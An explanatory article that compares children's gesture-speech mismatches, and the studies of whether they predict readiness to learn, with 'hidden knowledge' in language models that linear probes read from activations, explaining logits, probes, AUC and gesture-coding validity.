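# Gesture-Speech Mismatch and Reading Knowledge a Model Does Not Say

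## What are gesture-speech mismatch and hidden knowledge in a model?

In developmental psychology, a gesture-speech mismatch is an explanation in which the speaker's hands convey different information from the accompanying words. Psychologists have studied these mismatches since the 1980s, mostly in children, and have found that children who produce many of them tend to learn more from a lesson. Hidden knowledge is a newer term from research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model has hidden knowledge when the numbers it computes internally reveal right answers better than its output does. Both terms concern something that a listener or reader would miss by attending only to the words. It is an open question whether the resemblance goes any deeper, and whether researchers who study models could borrow methods from gesture research.

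### One child and one model

Suppose a nine-year-old gets the problem 3 + 4 + 5 = _ + 5 and writes 12 in the blank. When a researcher asks how she got her answer, she says "I added 3 plus 4 plus 5". As she speaks, she points at the 3, the 4, the 5 on the left, the 5 on the right, and then the blank. Her words describe adding the numbers before the equal sign, which gives 12. Her gestures include all four numbers, which add up to 17. The right answer is 7, because 7 + 5 equals the 12 on the left. She has expressed two different wrong ideas about the problem, one in speech and one in gesture.

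The numbers here are an illustration, but *Transitions in Concept Acquisition* (Goldin-Meadow, Alibali and Church, 1993) describes a real child who did the same thing with 5 + 3 + 4 = _ + 4.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) repeatedly asked a small language model whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The model answered YES every time, but a simple classifier could separate the true conclusions from the false ones using the model's internal numbers.

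The classifier recovered the right verdict, whereas the girl expressed a second mistake with her hands. Some children in gesture research do gesture a correct answer while saying a wrong one, but a mismatch doesn't require the gesture to be correct.

### The problems that children explain

The girl's problem tests mathematical equivalence, the principle that both sides of an equation stand for the same quantity. Most American fourth-graders lacked a firm grasp of it when Garber, Alibali and Goldin-Meadow (1998), in *Knowledge Conveyed in Gesture Is Not Tied to the Hands*, used problems of this kind. Children's errors on them are systematic, which makes the problems useful for research. Nine- and ten-year-olds commonly describe six procedures, and each has a recognizable form in words and another in gesture. For 3 + 4 + 5 = _ + 5 they look like this:

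| Procedure | In words | In gesture | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add all | Adds 3, 4, 5 and 5 | Points at all four numbers, then the blank | 17 |
| Add to equal sign | Adds 3, 4 and 5 | Points at the three left-hand numbers, then the blank | 12 |
| Carry | Copies the 3, since the right side has none | Points at the 3, then the blank | 3 |
| Equalize | Makes both sides total 12 | Sweeps across the left side, points at the equal sign, sweeps across the right side | 7 |
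| Grouping | Adds 3 and 4 | Makes a grabbing motion below the 3 and 4, then points at the blank | 7 |
| Add-subtract | Adds the left side, then takes away 5 | Points at the left-hand numbers, pulls a hand down under the right-hand 5, then points at the blank | 7 |

A child can combine a row from the words column with a different row from the gesture column, and one of the two may be correct. *Gestures can help children learn mathematics* (Seccia and Goldin-Meadow, 2024) describes a child who said he had added all the numbers while he pointed to only the two that give the right answer when grouped. Sometimes the gesture doesn't show a procedure. *The Mind Hidden in Our Hands* (Goldin-Meadow, 2024) gives the example of a nine-year-old who adds the left side of 3 + 5 + 7 = _ + 7 and writes 15, but places one hand under each 7. She seems to have noticed that the same number appears on both sides,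 which would let her ignore the 7s and add 3 and 5, though she hasn't done so.

The other standard task comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget and tests conservation, the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its arrangement changes. An experimenter pours water from a tall, narrow glass into a low, wide dish and asks whether the amount is still the same. Young children often say it has changed. Goldin-Meadow and Sandhofer (1999) describe a child who explained her answer by saying "this one's taller than that one" while showing the containers' widths with her hands. She held two vertical palms close together for the glass, then further apart for the dish.

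In a version with checkers, the experimenter lays out two equal rows and then spreads one out. One child in Seccia and Goldin-Meadow's account said that the spread-out row had more checkers "because you moved them". He moved his finger from the first checker in one row to the first in the other, then did the same with the second checkers, and so on down the rows. Pairing the checkers like this is an important step toward seeing that the rows have the same number, but he gave no hint of it in his speech.

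### What counts as a mismatch

In a mismatch, gesture and speech convey different information, but they need not conflict. The child with the glass and the dish expressed two compatible facts, that the glass is taller and that the dish is wider. A child who put those facts together would have a reason to doubt that the amount had changed. *Hand Gestures and How They Help Children Learn* gives a simpler example, in which a baby points at a ball and says "mine". The gesture indicates the object and the word indicates the owner, so the baby has in effect produced a two-part sentence. If the baby had said "ball" instead, researchers would call it a match.

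Adults do this too. Goldin-Meadow mentions a chemistry student who had to show that two molecules were stereoisomers (molecules with the same atoms and bonds in a different spatial arrangement). He never said anything about rotation, a key idea in the problem, but he rotated his hands as he talked.

A mismatch is a property of a single explanation. To describe a child, psychologists look at a set of explanations, usually six. Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow (1992), in *Is Gesture-Speech Mismatch A General Index of Transitional Knowledge?*, call a child discordant if at least half of the explanations contain a mismatch, and concordant otherwise. The label can depend on whether explanations without gesture are counted. Suppose a child gives two mismatches, one match and three explanations without gesture. Two out of six is 33 percent, so the child is concordant. If the researcher drops the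 explanations without gesture, two out of three is 67 percent and the child is discordant. Perry and colleagues count all six, on the grounds that an explanation in speech alone conveys one idea and so belongs with the matches.

Gesture-only knowledge is stricter than mismatch: it is an idea or procedure that a person expresses in gesture but never in speech across the entire set of problems. A child could produce many mismatches without having any gesture-only knowledge. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a child who adds all the numbers in gesture and adds up to the equal sign in speech on one problem, then swaps the two on the next. Both explanations are mismatches, but each procedure appears in speech once. Among 55 fourth-graders who solved fewer than half of their equivalence problems, Garber and colleagues found 18 with at least one procedure that appeared only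 in gesture. Such cases most resemble an answer that a model holds internally but never outputs.

### How a model gets from text to an answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes these lists. Each layer computes a new list for every token from the previous layer's lists, mixing in information from earlier in the text. By the later layers, the list for the last token of a question can reflect the whole question. Researchers call these lists activations, or hidden states. A small model might have a few dozen layers and about a thousand numbers in each list.

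At the end, the model turns its final activations, which are a list of numbers, into a token. It stores one row of weights for every token in its vocabulary. To score a token, it multiplies the activations by that token's row, number by number, and adds up the products. The sum is the token's score, or logit. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities, and the model either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. To write more than one token, it adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process.

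With only two numbers in the list, one can do the sum by hand. Say the final activations are (2, 1), the row for YES is (1, 0.5) and the row for NO is (0.5, 1). The logit for YES is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the logit for NO is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2. If these were the only two tokens, the model would give YES a probability of about 62 percent. The difference between the logits, here 0.5, is the logit margin. In symbols,

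*m* = *u* · *h*,

where *h* is the list of final activations and *u* is the YES row minus the NO row. A model that always takes the more probable of the two tokens answers YES when *m* is above zero and NO when it is below. The answer therefore keeps only the sign of the margin. Margins of 0.1 and 9 both come out as YES, and someone who sees just the answers can't distinguish a near tie from a landslide.

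### How a probe reads activations

A probe is a second, much simpler program that a researcher trains to predict some property from the activations. The usual choice is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

and treats a high *s* as evidence for, say, "this conclusion is true". The formula closely resembles the one for the logit margin. The difference lies in where the weights come from. The model acquired *u* during its own training, whereas the researcher chooses *w* and *b* with the right answers in hand, and can also take *h* from a middle layer instead of the last one.

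To train the probe, the researcher runs the model on a few hundred or a few thousand cases with known answers and saves the activations from one layer at one token. A fitting procedure (logistic regression, in the study by Villuri and colleagues) then adjusts the probe's weights, but not the language model's, until true cases tend to score high and false ones low.

Success on the cases used to fit the probe would prove little, because a probe with a thousand weights can fit chance features of a small collection and fail on everything else. The researcher therefore tests it on cases left out of the fitting. Villuri and colleagues had 30 patterns of logical argument, each written out in 20 subject areas. If they had held out individual arguments at random, the training set would have included every pattern, and the probe might have succeeded only because it had been trained on the same patterns.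 They trained it on 29 patterns, tested it on the thirtieth, and rotated until each pattern had served once as the test.

Researchers commonly use AUC (area under the curve) to summarize how well a probe's scores separate positive cases from negative ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives two true conclusions scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three false ones scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The 0.9 is higher than all three false scores, and the 0.6 is higher than two of them. The true conclusion therefore scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, for an AUC of about 0.83. Perfect sorting gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5.

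AUC depends only on the order of the scores. With a cutoff of 0.5, the probe in this example classifies four of the five conclusions correctly. If we add 1 to every score but keep the same cutoff, the probe classifies all five conclusions as true and gets only two right. The AUC is still 0.83 because the order hasn't changed. If a model answers YES to every question and we use its answers as scores, the scores are all equal. Every pair is then a tie, which counts as half a win, so the AUC is exactly 0.5.

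A model has hidden knowledge, in the strict sense, when its activations rank right answers above wrong ones better than its output probabilities do. Answering YES to every conclusion doesn't establish this, since the model could still give YES a higher probability for the true conclusions than for the false ones.

### The proposed correspondence

The two groups of researchers sometimes use almost the same words. Seccia and Goldin-Meadow say of children who mismatch that "they know more than they say". A paper on how models compare numbers in different notations is titled *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026). But shared wording is weak evidence of a shared phenomenon, and no published study appears to compare mismatching gestures with activations that disagree with outputs. Computer scientists have worked on giving language models gesture as an additional input, but that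 work concerns how machines interpret human gestures. The case for a parallel therefore has to draw on separate bodies of evidence. It rests on four pairings, and each row is a hypothesis to be tested.

| Child | Model | What would have to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Output | The words leave out information that bears on the task |
| Gesture | Activations | The missing information is present here |
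| Human coder | Probe | The reader finds the information and does not supply it |
| Later learning | Later training | A mismatch now predicts faster improvement |

One row can fail while another holds. For example, a probe might read a real signal that has no bearing on what the model would learn from more training, in which case the third row would hold and the fourth would not. The things paired in the second row also differ in practice, because anyone in the room can see a child's hands, but reading activations requires access to the inside of the model. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* compares models' stated answers with several readings of their hidden states, but could report only the stated answers for GPT-4.1, a closed commercial model.

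## Do mismatching gestures show which children are ready to learn?

The comparison between children's gestures and a model's activations is most useful if a mismatch predicts something. Gesture researchers use mismatches to predict readiness to learn, which is how much a child gains from a lesson given what she could do before it. Several studies suggest that mismatches do predict this, but most of the studies are small, and the result seems to depend on how researchers count mismatches and what they teach. Seccia and Goldin-Meadow state the finding without qualification, writing that children who produce mismatches on a mathematics problem "are ready to learn that problem".

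### Children who start ahead

In the 1960s and 1970s, developmental psychologists often studied readiness by giving children a set of conservation problems. They called a child transitional if she solved some but not all of them, and a nonconserver if she solved none. Transitional children were more likely than nonconservers to master conservation after training, which seemed to show that they had been more ready to learn.

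The psychologist Charles Brainerd objected in 1977 that the transitional children had simply started ahead. Suppose that on a six-question test, one child improves from three correct answers to five, and another from none to two. The first child ends up much closer to mastery, but both have gained two. Brainerd reanalysed many conservation studies using the difference between each child's pretest and posttest scores. According to Goldin-Meadow and colleagues, he found that the transitional children had made no more progress than the nonconservers.

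He also objected to using the same performance to decide both who was transitional and who had learned. To avoid circular reasoning, researchers need a sign of readiness that differs from their measure of learning. They also need to see it before the lesson, because calling children "ready" only after they have learned predicts nothing.

Robert Siegler had already found a sign of this kind in 1976. He asked five- and eight-year-olds which side of a balance scale would go down. Many children of both ages used the same wrong rule, comparing the weights and ignoring their distance from the center. Yet the eight-year-olds were more likely to learn a better rule from instruction. Their head movements suggested to Siegler that they had noticed the distances, and a later experiment confirmed that they had. This shows that children who give the same answers can know different things, but it isn't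 strong evidence that the head movements themselves predict learning, because the two groups also differed in age.

### Two studies of readiness

A count of mismatches can avoid Brainerd's problems because it comes from children's explanations and doesn't depend on how many answers they get right. In 1986 Ruth Breckinridge Church and Susan Goldin-Meadow counted mismatches in the explanations that five- to eight-year-olds gave on conservation tasks. Each child gave six explanations. The number of mismatches per child ranged from zero to six, and 46 percent of the children were discordant.

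Church and Goldin-Meadow counted a child as improved only if, after instruction, she gave a reason for conservation that she hadn't given on the pretest, such as that the water could be poured back. The discordant children improved more often. This measure isn't fully independent of the index, because the new reason had to be spoken and the index also depends on speech. Church therefore repeated the analysis in 1987 using the children's judgments about whether the amount had changed. Discordant children were again more likely to improve, and to keep the improvement at a later test.

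For a 1988 study of mathematical equivalence, Michelle Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow chose nine- and ten-year-olds who got all six pretest problems wrong. Because every child started from zero, a child's score after the lesson was also her gain. The researchers sorted the children by the usual cut-off of three mismatches in six explanations, then taught them the principle behind equivalence. To count as successful, a child had to do well on both a posttest with the same kind of addition problem and a generalization test with multiplication problems, which the lesson hadn't covered.

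Of the 13 discordant children, 8 succeeded (62 percent), compared with 6 of the 24 concordant children (25 percent). If discordance made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time, according to the test that Perry and colleagues used. Psychologists conventionally accept a result when that figure is below 5 percent. But if just one of the eight successful discordant children had failed, the same test would have given about 8 percent.

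Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow also checked whether the discordant children were just older or better at mathematics. They predicted success from age, grade, mathematical ability and discordance together, then removed each in turn. Only removing discordance made the prediction significantly worse. Church found a similar result for conservation in a similar analysis with age, the number of correct pretest judgments and the number of spoken reasons for conservation.

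By Brainerd's standards, then, the gesture studies do well, but the discordant children may still, in a sense, have started ahead. Two children who scored zero on the pretest both gave no right answers, but one may have noticed more about the problems. Gesture researchers wouldn't see this as a criticism, since they claim more or less the same thing, that gestures reveal a head start that answers don't. But it means that "ready to learn" could describe either a child who learns faster from the same starting point or one who was already partway there and needed less from the lesson, and the 1986 and 1988 studies can't distinguish between the two.

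### What happens when a child doesn't gesture

The 1988 result also depends on the decision to count explanations without gesture. In 1992 Perry and colleagues reanalysed the data without them:

| Explanations counted | Discordant children who succeeded | Concordant children who succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 8 of 13 (62%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Only those with gesture | 9 of 17 (53%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |

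The gap in the second row could easily be due to chance. In that row, four children have moved from concordant to discordant, and the seven who never gestured have dropped out. Both rows contain 14 successes, so all 14 children who passed both tests were among the 30 who gestured, and none were among the seven who didn't. Part of the apparent effect of mismatching may therefore be a difference between children who gesture and children who don't.

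Perry and colleagues did the recount because of another team's null result. In 1991 Addison Stone, Rebecca Webb and Shahrzad Mahootian tested 15-year-olds on a problem about what makes rods bend. To find out whether a factor such as thickness matters, a student has to compare two rods that differ only in that factor. In training, students chose between a pair of rods that made a fair comparison and a pair that didn't. Stone's team left out explanations without meaningful gestures and found that mismatches didn't predict who would learn. Among the students who couldn't do the task at first, 53 percent of the discordant ones and 44 percent of the concordant ones succeeded after training.

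Perry and colleagues argued in reply that the counting method had probably put some concordant students in the discordant group, since Stone's team classed 53 percent of its students as discordant, compared with 35 percent in the 1988 study. But they conceded that a recount would probably not separate the students who learned from those who failed both before and after training.

Perry and colleagues also suspected that the training with the rods was too narrow, like a lesson Perry had used in separate work. That lesson taught children a procedure for solving equivalence problems without the principle behind it. Discordant and concordant children then made about the same progress on addition problems, and almost nobody in either group could extend the procedure to multiplication. On this view, mismatches predict a change in understanding, which a lesson that only teaches a routine won't produce.

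That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a defender can blame the lesson whenever mismatches fail to predict learning. Researchers can avoid this by deciding beforehand what counts as a suitable lesson, for example by requiring that some children can apply what they learned to a new kind of problem. Stone's team hadn't shown this for the training it used, so neither the null result nor the reply to it is decisive.

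### From matching to mismatching and back

If mismatches mark a transition, children should pass through a period of mismatching as they learn. In 1993, Martha Alibali and Goldin-Meadow tested this by following fourth-graders' explanations through a pretest and a series of lessons on equivalence. Children who acquired the concept first expressed one wrong procedure in both speech and gesture, then a different procedure in each, and finally one correct procedure in both. In the 1988 study, about a third of the children who mismatched on the pretest gave matching, correct explanations after a single course of training, which is a rough estimate of how many complete the last step.

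Some mismatching is expected if gesture and speech don't change at exactly the same moment. A child who switches from adding up to the equal sign to making both sides equal will mismatch for a while whether her gestures or her speech change first, so a period of mismatching alone doesn't show that gesture leads. Stronger evidence comes from the procedures that children expressed in only one of the two, which was usually gesture. Across the 58 children in Alibali and Goldin-Meadow's study, the average child had 1.28 procedures on the pretest that appeared only in gesture and 0.28 that appeared only in speech. The 35 discordant children averaged 1.77 gesture-only procedures, compared with 0.52 for the 23 concordant children. These averages don't show whether a particular child's gestured procedure was the one she later put into words.

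The transition can also go backwards. In 1990 Church followed children's understanding of conservation over several months without training them. Many of the children whose gestures had mismatched their speech settled on a single idea that was still wrong. A mismatch therefore seems to mark a temporary state that might end in either a right idea or a wrong one, and what the child is taught in the meantime probably matters.

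### Upheaval or relevant knowledge?

Mismatching children might learn more for at least two reasons. One is that they have several ideas active at once and haven't settled on any of them, so they accept a new idea more easily. If so, it shouldn't matter much what their existing ideas are. Another is that a child's gestures contain something she needs for the right answer, and the lesson helps her use it.

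Goldin-Meadow and colleagues describe an experiment that supports the claim that mismatching children have more than one idea active. Children solved equivalence problems while trying to remember a list of words. Mismatching children and children whose gestures matched their speech both got virtually none of the problems right, but the mismatching children remembered fewer words. They seem to have been working harder to reach their wrong answers. Since they weren't explaining anything at the time, the second idea can't just be something a child makes up when an adult asks for an explanation. However, this result is compatible with both accounts of why mismatching children learn more.

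The two accounts are hard to separate with children, because even their wrong gestures tend to contain something useful. A child who points at all the numbers but talks only about the left side is wrong in both speech and gesture, but her gesture shows she has noticed the number on the right, which she will need to solve the problem.

*Unpacking the Gestures of Chemistry Learners* (Ping, Church and colleagues, 2021) reports a better test, with 43 adults aged 18 to 22 who had taken at least a year of chemistry but no organic chemistry. For each of six molecules, participants had to draw a stereoisomer or recognize that the molecule had none, then explain what they had done. After a two-minute lesson, they did the same with six new molecules.

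Ping and colleagues identified nine strategies in the explanations. Four were relevant to the problem, such as swapping two groups of atoms attached to the central carbon, or rotating the whole molecule to check whether it matched the original. Five were irrelevant, such as shortening a bond, which doesn't create a stereoisomer. Adults often used several strategies in one explanation, expressing some in both speech and gesture and others in only one. The researchers therefore recorded whether each strategy appeared in speech, in gesture or in both, rather than labeling the whole explanation a match or a mismatch.

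Participants who had expressed a larger number of relevant strategies only in gesture did better after the lesson, with a correlation of 0.40. No other kind of strategy predicted success, including relevant strategies in speech, with or without a matching gesture, and irrelevant strategies that appeared only in gesture. The prediction was no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted all gesture-only strategies together, regardless of relevance, or all relevant strategies together, whether they came in speech or gesture.

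If general upheaval were enough, irrelevant gestures would have predicted learning too, but they didn't. Ping and colleagues conclude that a mismatch helps only when the gesture contains something relevant to the solution. They think mismatches probably do reflect upheaval, but that upheaval alone doesn't lead people toward the right answer.

The study gives stronger evidence that relevant gestures predict learning than that other factors don't. The lesson was brief, and participants got a problem right only if they gave both a correct drawing and a complete spoken explanation. Only nine people got any problem right afterwards, and none got more than three. The main analysis used seven predictors to explain those few successes, so its estimates are unstable. Relevant gestures predicted success when they were the only predictor, and this held under two looser scoring methods. But an effect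 of irrelevant gestures would have to be large to be detected in so small a group. Their estimated effect was toward less learning.

### Other tasks and other laboratories

Most of these studies come from Goldin-Meadow and her collaborators, but a different group in Britain also found support. In *More gestures than answers*, Pine, Lufkin and Messer, of the University of Hertfordshire and South Bank University, went back to videotapes of children playing with balance beams. The beams were wooden strips, some with blocks attached, and a child had to place each one on a narrow support so it stayed level. Many children think that everything balances in the middle, which is wrong for a beam with more weight at one end.

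Of 140 children aged five to nine, 41 could already balance the beams and explain why, leaving 99. Pine and colleagues coded whether each child's speech and gestures referred to weight, distance or the middle of the beam. A child might say that a beam balanced "because it is in the middle" while moving closed fingers up and down over one end, the usual gesture for weight. They called a child discordant after just one mismatch, a much lower cut-off than in the 1988 equivalence study.

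All the children then watched an adult balance two beams, and about half of them also had to explain what they saw. Children counted as improved if they moved up a scale based on how well they balanced the beams and explained them. Of the 36 discordant children, 28 (78 percent) improved, as did about half of the 63 concordant ones. Pine and colleagues found no reliable link between discordance and a child's starting level on the scale, so Brainerd's objection doesn't seem to explain the result.

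Among children who only watched, 72 percent of the discordant and 41 percent of the concordant ones improved. Among those who also explained what they saw, 83 and 62 percent improved, a gap that wasn't statistically significant. Both gaps are sizable, and Pine and colleagues found no reliable difference between them when they tested for one. The results therefore don't show that mismatches matter more when the teaching is weaker, as they might if ready children can learn even from a poor lesson.

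The pattern also appears in deaf children who use American Sign Language. Students whose gestures expressed different ideas from their signs were ready to learn to solve problems about the equal sign, according to PsyPost's *Deaf children's gesture mismatches provide clues to learning moments*. Gesture and sign both use the hands, so a mismatch can be informative even when neither idea is spoken. Gibson, Gunderson and colleagues (2019) found in *Number Gestures Predict Learning of Number Words* that children's gestures for numbers predicted which of them would learn number words. Goldin-Meadow was an author of both studies.

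Her own group got a less favorable result. In *The effects of gesture and action training on the retention of math*, Kersey, Carrazza and colleagues (2024) taught 71 third- and fourth-graders who had solved none of the equivalence problems on a pretest. Each child learned to say "I want to make one side equal to the other side" while either gesturing or moving number tiles. On tests given immediately, a day later and four weeks later, the children solved about half the problems on average, so the lesson worked.

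About 20 of the children had produced at least one mismatch before the lesson, and 30 had gestured without a mismatch. The two groups did equally well on the later tests (*p* = 0.84), even though the mismatching children had expressed more ideas beforehand. They used 3.5 different strategies on average, compared with 2.0 for the others, and the whole difference was in their gestures.

One possible reason is that Kersey and colleagues left out the 20 children who didn't gesture. The gap in the 1988 study also shrank when Perry and colleagues left such children out. Another is that the lesson combined one strategy in words with a different one in movement. If having two ideas at once helps children learn, the lesson may have given the children who matched a second idea. Both explanations are speculative, and with only 50 children the researchers could have missed a modest effect. But the result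 is hard to reconcile with the unqualified statement that children who mismatch are ready to learn, unless the children who match are ready too.

Kersey and colleagues did find a narrower role for mismatches in a second experiment, in which another 71 children practiced both with the tiles and with gestures. Children who hadn't mismatched did better if they moved the tiles before gesturing, but the order made no difference for children who had mismatched. Mismatches may sometimes be more useful for choosing a lesson than for predicting how much a child will learn from it.

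### How well mismatches predict

A difference between group averages doesn't tell a teacher much about one child. In the 1988 study, 6 of the 14 children who succeeded were concordant, so a teacher who looked only for discordant children would have missed them. On the balance beam task, more than half of the children who improved were concordant.

AUC, the measure that researchers use for probes, can also measure how well mismatches identify the children who are ready to learn. If we treat the label as a score, with discordant above concordant, the published proportions give an AUC of about 0.68 for the equivalence study and 0.63 for the balance beam study. Both are better than chance, which is 0.5, but too low to sort children reliably. The exact number of mismatches might predict better than a yes-or-no label, which gives many children the same score.

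The small samples matter more because so many of the studies share authors and methods. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists the 1986 conservation study and Alibali and Goldin-Meadow's 1993 study under the same grant from the US National Institutes of Health. A group that works together for decades also shares habits, such as how to treat an explanation without gesture, and the 1992 recount shows how much that choice can matter. The shared grant itself is no reason to doubt the results, and it is to the group's credit that its members published both the recount and the null result of 2024. The balance-beam study is valuable because a separate team reached a similar conclusion with its own task and coding scheme, but the study of bending rods shows that outside teams don't always find the effect.

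These studies are also all correlational with respect to mismatches. Researchers can assign children to different lessons, but they can't assign spontaneous gestures, and discordant children might differ from concordant ones in some other way that helps them learn. That difference probably isn't a general habit of gesturing while talking. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues report that children who mismatched on equivalence, which they were still learning, tended not to do so on conservation, which they had mastered. A child can even be discordant on one mathematical concept and concordant on another. A more specific cause is harder to rule out. For example, a child who finds equations interesting might look at them more closely, which would show in her gestures, and also pay more attention to the lesson. To find out whether gesturing itself helps children learn, researchers have to change how children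 gesture.

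## How do researchers know what a gesture means?

To count mismatches, researchers have to decide what a child's hands expressed. If a coder sees a child point at four numbers and writes down "add all", but the child never thought of adding them, the mismatch isn't real. Gesture researchers try to prevent such errors with strict coding rules, and in one study they also tested their interpretations against children's own judgments. The test supported the coding as a whole, but particular gestures may still have been misread.

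### From a videotape to a list

Before interpreting gestures, a coder has to separate them from other movements. Cartmill, Demir and Goldin-Meadow (2012), in *Studying Gesture*, count a movement as a gesture if it is part of an intentional attempt to communicate but doesn't act directly on an object. A child who twists the lid of a jar while looking at her mother is trying to open the jar. If she makes the same twist in the air, she is gesturing. The coder describes each gesture by the hand's shape, movement and location.

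This description doesn't determine what the gesture means. A hand rotating in the air could mean "twirl" when a child is describing a ballerina, or "open this" when she wants help with a jar. The meaning of a pointing gesture depends even more on context, since it comes from whatever the finger points at. Cartmill and colleagues therefore recommend creating a new set of meanings for each task.

For equivalence problems, researchers use a lexicon that pairs each spoken procedure with a gesture. Perry and colleagues explain that they build it by watching a pilot group, noting which gestures accompany each spoken response, and taking the most frequent gesture as the equivalent. If children who say they added all the numbers usually point at all the numbers, researchers take that string of points to mean "add all". They also apply the lexicon when a gesture accompanies different words, so they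 have to assume that the gesture keeps its meaning.

Some ideas have no entry in researchers' lists of gestures. For example, children often justify conservation by saying that two rows of checkers had the same number before, so they still do. *Gestures convey substantive information about a child's thoughts to ordinary listeners* (Goldin-Meadow and Sandhofer, 1999) lists no gesture for this explanation, so a coder could find it only in speech.

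Garber and colleagues coded speech and gesture separately. One coder listened to each explanation with the picture off and identified the procedure the child described. A second coder watched with the sound off and identified the procedure in the child's gestures. If the second coder had just heard "I added 3 plus 4 plus 5", they might have seen the same procedure in an ambiguous gesture, or looked for a different one.

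Coders who work without sound can also miss why a gesture takes the form it does. Alibali, Flevares and Goldin-Meadow (1997), in *Assessing knowledge conveyed in gesture*, describe a child who explained 5 + 6 + 7 = _ + 7 by pointing at the three left-hand numbers, withdrawing the hand, and then pointing at the blank and the right-hand 7. They coded this as equalize because the child had indicated the two sides separately. Without the break, it would have looked much like add all. But the child's spoken explanation also had two parts, a sum of the left side to 18 and then "I added 18 plus 7". The break in the gesture might reflect only the break in the speech, not an idea of equality, and a coder who can't hear the speech can't tell which.

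For each child, Garber and colleagues then listed the procedures that appeared in speech across the six explanations and those that appeared in gesture. A procedure was gesture-only if it appeared only on the gesture list. Suppose a child talks about adding up to the equal sign in all six explanations, but her gestures show that procedure in four and "add all" in the other two. Her gesture-only procedure is then "add all," and the other four common procedures are on neither list.

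### Agreement between coders

To check the coding, Garber and colleagues had a second person code some of the explanations. The coders agreed on 98 percent of spoken explanations but 86 percent of gestured ones. They also agreed 93 percent of the time on whether a procedure had appeared in speech or gesture across a child's whole set of explanations. Each figure comes from about 60 cases. These percentages include agreement by chance, which could be considerable if most children use the same one or two procedures.

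These figures measure reliability, which is whether different coders give a gesture the same meaning. Validity is whether the child has the idea that the coders attribute to her. A reading can be reliable without being valid, because two coders who use the same mistaken lexicon will make the same mistakes. A probe's readings can also be reliable without being valid.

### Asking children to rate solutions

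To test validity, Garber and colleagues needed evidence of a child's ideas that didn't come from her gestures, so they had children judge ready-made solutions.

The researchers started with 64 fourth-graders from parochial schools in Chicago. They left out six who had solved at least half of the problems, one whose gestures were off camera, and two who gave every solution the same rating. The remaining 55 children solved six problems on paper and explained their answers at a chalkboard.

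A second experimenter then wrote a new problem on the board, filled in the blank, and asked the child whether the solution was Right, Maybe Right, Maybe Wrong or Wrong. She told the child that a problem might have more than one possible solution. For each of six problems, the child rated six solutions, one for each common procedure. For 3 + 4 + 5 = _ + 5, the wrong solutions were 17, 12 and 3. The three correct procedures all give 7, so the experimenter distinguished them by writing 7 for equalize, "3 + 4" for grouping and "12 − 5" for add-subtract. The children didn't have to explain anything, and gesture played no part in the task.

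The researchers scored the ratings from 4 for Right down to 1 for Wrong. They first checked the method on the 37 children who had not expressed any of the six procedures in gesture alone. These children gave an average of 2.92 to solutions from procedures they had expressed in speech and 1.77 to solutions from procedures they had never expressed. The ratings therefore reflected what the children thought.

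The other 18 children each had at least one gesture-only procedure. The researchers dropped one boy who had rated procedures he never expressed above those he did. The first row of the table gives the average ratings for the remaining 17:

| Solutions compared | Children | Spoken | Gesture-only | Never expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six, rated separately | 17 | 2.99 | 2.05 | 1.55 |
| Correct solutions treated as interchangeable | 16 | 3.03 | 1.86 | 1.25 |
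| Wrong solutions only | 8 | 3.17 | 2.31 | 1.17 |

The children rated gesture-only procedures higher than procedures they had never expressed, as one would expect if the coders had read the gestures correctly. The difference would rarely arise by chance (*p* < 0.001). But the average rating for gesture-only procedures was 2.05, almost exactly Maybe Wrong. The children called gesture-only solutions Right more often than solutions they had never expressed, but on average they still rejected them, only less firmly.

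The second row deals with a problem in the design. A child who had gestured grouping might not recognize "3 + 4" as a solution, or might find 7 just as acceptable. Garber and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, this time accepting any of the three correct solutions as a match for any of the three correct procedures, and found the same pattern.

Many of the gesture-only procedures were correct, so the children may have had a vague sense that 7 was a good answer and rated it highly regardless of what they had gestured. To test this, the researchers discarded every rating of a correct solution. That left eight children who had expressed a wrong procedure only in gesture. They rated it 2.31 on average, compared with 1.17 for wrong procedures they had never expressed. Since every solution in this comparison was wrong, a preference for correct solutions can't explain the difference.

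Some wrong solutions may still be more tempting than others. The imaginary child who gestured add all would rate both 17, her gesture-only solution, and 3, a solution she had never expressed. But 3 may look strange to almost every child, including those who have never thought of adding all the numbers. It would be better to compare ratings of a single solution, such as 17, to see whether children who had gestured add all rated it higher than children who had never expressed it. Garber and colleagues don't report this comparison. With 17 children, they might not have had enough cases for each procedure.

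The researchers conclude that the children intended the meanings that the experimenters assigned to their gestures. The ratings support only the weaker claim that, on average, a child finds a solution more acceptable if coders have seen its procedure in her gestures. They don't confirm that coders read any particular gesture correctly, and a child can find a solution acceptable without having meant to communicate it.

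### Can untrained adults read the gestures?

Alibali and colleagues tested whether people with no training in coding would see the same meanings in gestures as trained coders, who use a lexicon and can replay the video. If only trained coders could find these meanings, the meanings might come from the lexicon rather than the gestures.

Researchers showed videos of 12 fourth-graders to 20 undergraduates and 20 current or former teachers. Every child described a wrong procedure in speech. Six expressed the same procedure in gesture, and the other six expressed a different one. The adults watched each video twice and then described the child's reasoning in their own words. The researchers looked for additions, which were procedures an adult mentioned that the child had not stated in speech.

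The adults made more additions when the child's gestures mismatched. Of the 94 additions they made about the mismatching children, 49 corresponded to the child's gesture. Some of these could be coincidence, because an adult who knows how to solve the problem might mention grouping anyway. Alibali and colleagues therefore paired each mismatching child with one who had said the same thing and also gestured it. On average, each adult mentioned the gestured procedure for 1.23 of the six mismatching children, but mentioned the same procedures for only 0.28 of their six partners. Adults were therefore picking up information from the gestures, though only about a fifth of the time.

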